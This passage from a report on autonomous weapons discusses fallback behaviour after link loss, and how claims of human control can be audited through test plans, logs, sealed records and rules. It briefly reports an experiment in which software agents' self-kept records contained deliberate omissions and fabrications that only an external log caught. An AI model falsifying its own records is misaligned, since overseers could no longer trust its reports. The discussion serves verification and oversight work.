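Those who favour aborting argue that the operator may have chosen the wrong target, or civilians may arrive after the choice, and once the link fails nobody can notice this and call off the attack. They conclude that the weapon should abort, because the military can usually try an aborted attack again but cannot undo a death.

The law of armed conflict gives this argument some support. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Without a link, the operator may never learn that the target is wrong.

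Supporters of letting the weapon continue can reply that the operator often had little time left anyway. In the earlier armed-drone examples, a problem had to appear at least 7.9 seconds before impact for the operator to respond in time if the link worked, and about 19 seconds before impact if jamming cut the link for the last 12.5 seconds, so jamming removed only about 11 seconds of useful oversight.

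For that operator, the oversight lost is always the time left before impact when the link fails, minus the 1.5 seconds the drone needs to break off. That is 11 seconds if the link fails 12.5 seconds before impact, and 58.5 seconds if it fails a minute before. In the busy town, the chance of a relevant change is about 2% in the first case and 9% in the second. With the invented values above, the drone should finish the attack in the first case and abort in the second. The argument for aborting is therefore strongest when the link fails early.

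Some attacks also can't be delayed. A missile launcher may be about to fire at a city, and another drone would arrive too late to stop it. The harm from the launch then counts towards A, the harm caused by aborting. But a commander usually knows before take-off whether a target is this urgent, and can choose the default accordingly.

#### Where an aborted drone comes down

Aborting can also endanger people directly. An armed drone that turns back may crash among its own side's soldiers. If it lands in a field, a farmer or a child may find it weeks later. A drone that holds until its battery runs out may fall somewhere nobody chose. The 2023 directive does not apply to unexploded ordnance, so it offers little guidance on an armed drone that lands without exploding.

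This is a serious objection to telling a weapon only to abort, but a weaker reason to let it finish the attack. A strike on the wrong people is certain to set off the explosive, while a drone on the ground may hurt nobody. In the town example, if aborting does as much harm as a successful strike does good, the limit on p rises from 4.8% to 9.5%, and the drone could fly without oversight for about a minute instead of 29 seconds. The better remedy is to make aborting safer by choosing, before launch, an empty place within reach where the drone can come down, and by designing the weapon to be unlikely to explode there.

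A strict abort rule could also encourage armed forces to build weapons with no link, because those would have no connection to lose. The rule would reduce human control if it led them to replace a drone that an operator could usually recall with one that nobody could. It should therefore also cover weapons without links.

### Conditions both sides could accept

People who want live supervision of every attack will accept only aborting or holding as the default, while those who want weapons to keep fighting under wide-area jamming will want some of them to search for targets. The replies above suggest conditions for a middle option, in which a weapon may finish an attack but not choose a new target.

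**The target must stay the same.** A person must have selected the particular target before the link failed. The weapon may finish the attack only if it has kept that target in view or if the target is fixed at a known place. If it loses sight of a moving vehicle, it should not attack another vehicle of the same type. This rule allows most of the attacks that short-range jamming would stop, and a person still chooses the target.

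**Permission to finish must expire.** The time limit should start when the link fails and depend on the surroundings, as the limit of nine minutes and 29 seconds does in the example. People should set it before launch, and the weapon should not be able to extend it. The HALO Act bars weapons that use AI in targeting from extending their time limits without explicit human authorisation, but it does not require a separate limit for link loss.

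**Onboard software may cancel the attack but not redirect it.** If the weapon detects people near the target, it should abort. With the same invented values, if the software caught 80% of the changes that would have made an operator cancel, the limit in the busy town would rise from 29 seconds to a little over two minutes. False alarms would cancel some attacks needlessly, and an enemy could put dummies or even real civilians beside a target to make the weapon abort. But mistakenly cancelling an attack is usually less harmful than mistakenly attacking somebody else.

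**The weapon must not resume its attack automatically when the link returns.** If it has been holding, it should strike only after the operator has looked at the scene again and approved the strike. Otherwise it could carry out an attack that the operator would now reject.

**Each flight needs a safe place to abort.** If none is within reach, planners should know this before launch and count it as a reason not to send the weapon.

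Whether a weapon should search for new targets after losing its link remains in dispute. The case for allowing it is strongest when the enemy can jam a large area, the targets are ships or incoming missiles, and few civilians are nearby. An exception for those cases could require senior approval for a named type of target, in a defined area and for a limited time. A gun that defends an uncrewed boat against missiles would be easier to approve than a drone that hunts for lorries, because a missile is much harder to confuse with anything civilian.

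## How a claim about autonomy can be audited

A rule that lets a weapon finish an attack but forbids it to choose a new target works only if someone can find out which it did. Watching the weapon is rarely enough, because a remotely flown drone and an autonomous one can take the same path to the same target. Their hardware may also be identical. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that converting a semi-autonomous weapon to full autonomy could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". An inspector who examines a drone therefore cannot know what software it will run later.

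### Demonstrations that misled their audiences

People can easily mistake remote control for autonomy in robot demonstrations. In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots entertained guests at a company party. They spoke without delay and moved confidently in a dark room, but people were controlling them remotely, according to heise online's *We, Robots*. The newsletter Understanding AI concludes that the robots' hardware was good enough to tend a bar but their software was not. The party was therefore fair evidence of the robots' physical abilities but poor evidence of what they could do without a human operator.

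Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, by a researcher who spent a year inside a robotics lab, describes two similar cases. At a technology conference, a humanoid hugged a speaker at his request while an operator with a virtual-reality headset, out of the audience's sight, controlled its every movement. At a robot race, two engineers steered a humanoid by keyboard and remote control, and two more supported a frame to catch it if it fell, but the camera showed only the robot. The University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* reports that when the company 1X launched its household robot Neo as "consumer-ready" in October 2025, a person off to the side was steering it.

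Audiences have since become suspicious, but this does not make them better judges. In May 2026 the company Figure streamed several days of humanoid robots sorting packages, and many viewers commented that someone must be secretly operating them, according to IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026). In December 2025 an Optimus robot handing out water in Miami raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The gesture looked a lot like an operator taking off a headset, which suggests remote control but does not establish who was in control.

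A sceptic could ask the company to block the robot's radio links and repeat the task. If the robot carries on, nobody was steering it over those links during that run. If it stops, it needed a link, but perhaps to a computer in a data centre rather than to a person.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"This drone is autonomous" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may have little bearing on the others.

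| Claim | Example | Main evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | The drone can choose a target by itself | Software, design documents, tests | Whether anyone lets it |
| What it may do | The unit may not use that function | Orders, approvals, settings | Whether the crew complied |
| What it did | An operator chose the lorry in Tuesday's strike | Records of commands and modes | What it will do next time |

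Eide and Holt built their scheme for workplace robots on the difference between what a robot can do and what it is allowed to do. Journalists covering the Kargu-2 in Libya mistook a claim about what the weapon could do for a claim about what it had done. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted standard or benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous, so an auditor has to state a definition before checking even a claim about ability.

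*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) offers a method for stating such claims. The method concerns software agents that do things like send emails, but it also applies well to machines. Before looking at any evidence, the auditor fixes four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

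The claim "A person approves every strike" fails this test. A version that passes might read, "In March, under version 3 of the unit's rules, an operator marked every vehicle that the unit's drones attacked, before the final approach began." The auditor would also name the control stations' command logs and the drones' own logs as the records to check.

The auditor can then judge the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". One proven exception contradicts the claim, even if half the other records are missing. Supporting it is much harder, because the auditor must also establish that no attack is missing from the records. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check for tampering, but the mail server delivered four.

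For drones, the armoury's records could be used to check whether the flight records are complete. If the armoury issued 40 drones in March and got five back, the unit should have records of 35 one-way flights. If the unit produces only 33, the claim is not yet supported, though the other two drones may have crashed.

### Reading the design and cutting the link

A *design review* examines the machine's software and documents to find out which functions it has and who can switch them on. It is the best way to find a function that nobody has used yet. But reading the code of a trained neural network reveals little about how it will respond to an unfamiliar scene. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) adds that performance can drift after deployment, so even a thorough review becomes less reliable over time.

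For weapons, the larger obstacle is access. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject software inspections as much too intrusive. Even if they agreed and the inspectors found nothing, the owner could upload a different version soon afterwards. Inspectors could record a *hash* of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the file, and compare it on the next visit. That would reveal a lasting change but not one that the owner had reversed before then.

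A *link-loss test* needs less access, because the owner does not have to disclose any code. The auditor cuts the link on a test range and observes the machine's fallback behavior directly. However, the owner knows a test is under way and can leave the forbidden function switched off. The test also covers only the situations the auditor thought to try.

### A plan with 60 cells

Suppose an auditor tests an armed drone without a live warhead. The drone has three modes. In manual mode, the operator steers. In guided mode, the drone steers itself to a target the operator has marked. In route mode, it follows a stored path and is not allowed to attack. The operator's link to the drone can be working, degraded, lost or just restored. The mission has five phases: take-off, transit, search, attack and recovery.

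**3 modes × 4 link states × 5 phases = 60 combinations**

The auditor writes down the expected behaviour for each combination before the first flight, so that the maker can't later explain a surprise as intended. Here are the 12 cells for the attack phase, using the conditions proposed earlier for finishing an attack.

| Mode | Working | Degraded | Lost | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Goes where the operator steers | Warns the operator; breaks off if the video is too late to steer by | Breaks off and flies to the safe place | Waits for the operator to take command |
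| Guided | Follows the marked target; obeys an order to cancel | The same, and warns that an order may arrive late | Follows only the marked target, and only until the time limit | Obeys an order to cancel; needs new approval if it has broken off |
| Route | Refuses to attack | Refuses to attack | Refuses to attack | Refuses to attack |

The cells in the bottom row are worth testing because the drone should never attack in route mode. If it does, it has a function its maker did not declare.

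One flight per cell proves little. To be 95% confident that the drone fails less than 5% of the time in a given cell, the auditor needs 59 passes in a row, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. For all 60 cells, that comes to 3,540 flights. Flying the 12 attack cells 59 times each and the other 48 ten times each would reduce the total to 1,188. Simulation can replace many of these flights if the auditor first checks that the simulated drone behaves like the real one.

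#### What an update adds

Now the maker releases an update with a fourth mode, in which the drone searches for the marked vehicle after losing sight of it. The new mode has to work in four link states and five phases, so the plan grows from 60 to 80 cells.

Some of the old results are also no longer valid. The drone enters the new mode from guided mode, so the 20 guided cells need retesting. If the update also replaces the software that outlines vehicles for the operator in manual mode, so do eight manual cells, which cover the search and attack phases in all four link states. With the new mode's own cells, that makes 48 to test. For the remaining 32, a random sample should be enough, unless the update changed something they all share, such as the timer that declares the link lost.

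The cells describe what the drone does within each mode, but not when it may change modes. Adding a fourth mode to the original three raises the number of possible switches from six to 12, and the auditor should check each of the six new ones. The maker promised that the drone would enter the new mode when a tree hides the lorry. If it enters that mode whenever the link fails, it may be looking for something to attack.

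Updates can quickly multiply the auditor's work. If the same update also let the drone use a satellite relay, and the auditor counted that as a fifth link state, the plan would have 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 cells.

### Logs and captured drones

Tests show what a machine can do under test conditions, but an investigator needs records to learn what it did on a particular occasion. A useful log contains each command, each change of mode and what caused it, the state of the link, and the time the operator marked a target.

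The main weakness of this log is that the machine or its owner usually writes it. Engineers often protect logs with a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. But a hash chain can't reveal entries that the machine never wrote. Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (2026) with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in software agents' records. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

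The services that coordinate civil drone flights keep their own data. *A Systematic Security Testing Approach for InterUSS-based environments* (2026), about software that connects such services, recommends hash chains and storage that nobody can overwrite. An investigator could compare a drone's log with the traffic service's record of the same flight, but no such neutral service keeps records on a battlefield.

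A captured drone provides evidence its owner did not choose to release. Its hardware and code can reveal much about its abilities, as they did with the Molniya drones. If its memory survives, it may still hold the last mode and any stored target. But most captured drones crashed or failed to explode, so they may not be typical. The captor also has a reason to publish only what embarrasses the enemy. Outside experts would need a complete copy of the memory, made before anyone experimented with it, to check the captor's interpretation.

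### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way for a state to prove human control afterwards without opening its weapons to inspectors. It works as follows:

1. The control station saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, stores a hash of that record and the time of the order to attack.
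3. A second glass box on the weapon stores the time at which it fired and a hash of its own data. The station sends its code to this box over the link.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes regularly, while the state keeps the records themselves.
5. If someone later questions an attack, the state hands over the record. The inspectors compute its hash again and compare.

If the two hashes match, the state has not altered the record since the attack. The order must also be timestamped before the shot. Altmann would wait some months before requesting records, so that they would no longer help an enemy. Inspectors could choose attacks at random or because something looked odd, such as a swarm splitting into more groups than its operators could plausibly have controlled.

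Random checks can work well if violations are not too rare. Suppose a state recorded 1,000 attacks, and in ten of them no person chose the target. A random sample of 100 has a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a sample of 300 has a 97% chance.

The scheme works better for a drone that fires a missile and flies home than for one that destroys itself. Altmann suggests that the second kind send its data to the control station before impact, but jamming is a serious problem. If the link drops 12.5 seconds before impact, the station's record can show that the operator marked a lorry, but not whether the drone hit that lorry or a different one. Inspectors would have to compare the marked image with the wreck or with footage from another drone. If jamming began before the operator had marked anything, the station's record could have the same gap whether the drone crashed during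 a legitimate flight or carried out a forbidden autonomous attack.

### What the rules require

#### Testing and monitoring

US weapons rules already contain part of the 60-cell plan. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines an operating state as a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. After a weapon's first operational tests, further testing must identify any new operating states created by a change. Each new or revised state then needs additional testing, as directed by the department's head of operational testing. Changes to the *state transition matrix*, a table of the states a weapon can move to from each other state, "may require" new tests of the whole system.

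The word "may" leaves a lot of discretion. An update that only lets a drone switch by itself between two existing modes adds no new state but could remove the operator from the decision. That is a good reason to require at least some retesting when the matrix changes.

The directive also requires monitoring after fielding to detect changes in the design or surroundings that call for more tests. Weapons must use technology that "relevant personnel" can audit, meaning insiders rather than outsiders. Before fielding, officials must confirm that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, but reprogramming a weapon can also make its last inspection out of date.

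#### Waivers and records

The secretary of defense must now tell Congress when the deputy secretary waives senior review of a weapon. Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 gives the secretary 30 days to notify the defence committees, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, so the public may learn very little. The requirement covers only waivers, so it does not apply if officials decide that a weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

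The directive does not explicitly require a record of every attack. The HALO Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would require one for weapons that use AI in targeting. The record would cover target selection data, the system's "decision logic" and the operator's actions, in enough detail for a later review of compliance. The bill would also create a central repository for incidents and failures. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require logging and record retention before deployment, and normally 15 days' notice to Congress before the first use of a new category of high-consequence military AI. Neither bill's record-keeping requirement specifies that someone independent of the operating unit must keep a second record, which seems to be the most valuable part, going by Zhao's argument.

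#### Civil machines

For civil machines, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Zhao says this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for one group of uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, and notes that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is more specific. It requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over and when it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. Investigators can use these records to establish whether the driver or the car was in control. The regulation is written for cars with a driver inside, so a robotaxi's recorder would also need entries for remote staff.

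Fewer rules cover the disclosure of remote assistance. No US federal rule appears to require robotaxi companies to publish how often their cars request help. Just Tech reports that in early 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer testified to the Senate that its cars rely on remote staff in the Philippines in situations they cannot resolve. The testimony came weeks after a Waymo car struck a child near a school. The public would learn much more if companies had to report the number of requests per thousand kilometres, particularly if they also had to report how often the remote person drove the car and how often nobody answered in time.

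### A level that a robot can lose

Eide and Holt's ARC scheme ties a robot's permission to a continuing record, whereas most approvals depend on a judgement at one moment. Each permission starts as provisional, becomes *earned* through logged, supervised work, and can later be suspended or revoked.

To qualify for conditional autonomy in an institution, a robot must meet the limits on hours and interventions described earlier. It must also have no unresolved serious incident and follow its fallback procedure at least 98% of the time. That procedure is to secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. If the robot recovers by luck, the event counts against it.

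A robot that later fails to meet its conditions is suspended and drops one level automatically. A minor injury or near miss also triggers suspension, and a serious injury ends the permission. The automatic drop is the scheme's best feature, because a manager who is short of staff would otherwise find reasons to keep the robot running.

It also gives the site a reason not to record interventions. The intervention rate counts only interventions caused by the robot's behaviour, and someone at the site has to decide which ones those are. A nurse who nudges a stuck robot past a doorway may not think of it as an intervention. Eide and Holt propose anchoring signed assessments on a public blockchain, but they acknowledge that this proves only that a document existed at a certain time and has not changed since.

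The 98% threshold is also unreliable when there are few fallback events. A robot needs at least 50 events before it can fail once and still pass. With five events it must succeed every time, but a robot that follows the procedure just 80% of the time would do so in about a third of cases. Supervisors could fix this by staging faults, including lost links, until there are enough events to judge.

### Secrecy and cheating

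Armed forces will object that audits reveal secrets, since records of attacks show how good the sensors are, how crews make decisions and how quickly they react. Sealing the records removes much of this risk, because outsiders hold only hashes, from which nobody can reconstruct the originals. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is slightly too optimistic, because each hash comes with a readable time, and a list of times reveals how many attacks a unit makes and when. Inspectors could reduce this risk by collecting the hashes less often.

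Disclosure after an incident is harder to limit. If one hash covers the whole record, blacking out a single frame of video will make the record fail the comparison. The glass box should store separate hashes for the commands, the times and each stretch of video. A state could then prove when its operator marked the target without handing over all the video.

The other objection is that states will cheat. Altmann acknowledges that a US commission on AI and national security concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". The commission also recommended looking for ways to verify it. A state could keep unregistered drones without glass boxes, or have a soldier at the console approve whatever the software proposes, so that the records show human approval every time.

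The records would help somewhat against the second trick. If one soldier approved 300 targets at a second each, the times would show it, and inspectors wouldn't need to know what the soldier was thinking. Unregistered drones are a bigger problem, because hashes give no information about weapons outside the system. Gubrud and Altmann reply that militarily useful autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing, which is hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they propose adding routine inspections of factories and bases, backed by national intelligence.

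This reply is strongest for large programmes and much weaker for a handful of cheap drones with altered software, like the ten that reportedly attacked near Chasiv Yar. Even Ukraine's allies might have noticed nothing in that case. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and that the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

A treaty would also need a rule for missing records. Counting every gap as a violation could make a state guilty because a shell destroyed the records at its control station, while ignoring all gaps would make losing records the easiest way to cheat. A workable rule might treat a single loss as inconclusive but make record-keeping a separate duty, so that a state that repeatedly lost the records of disputed attacks would be in breach regardless of what its drones had done.
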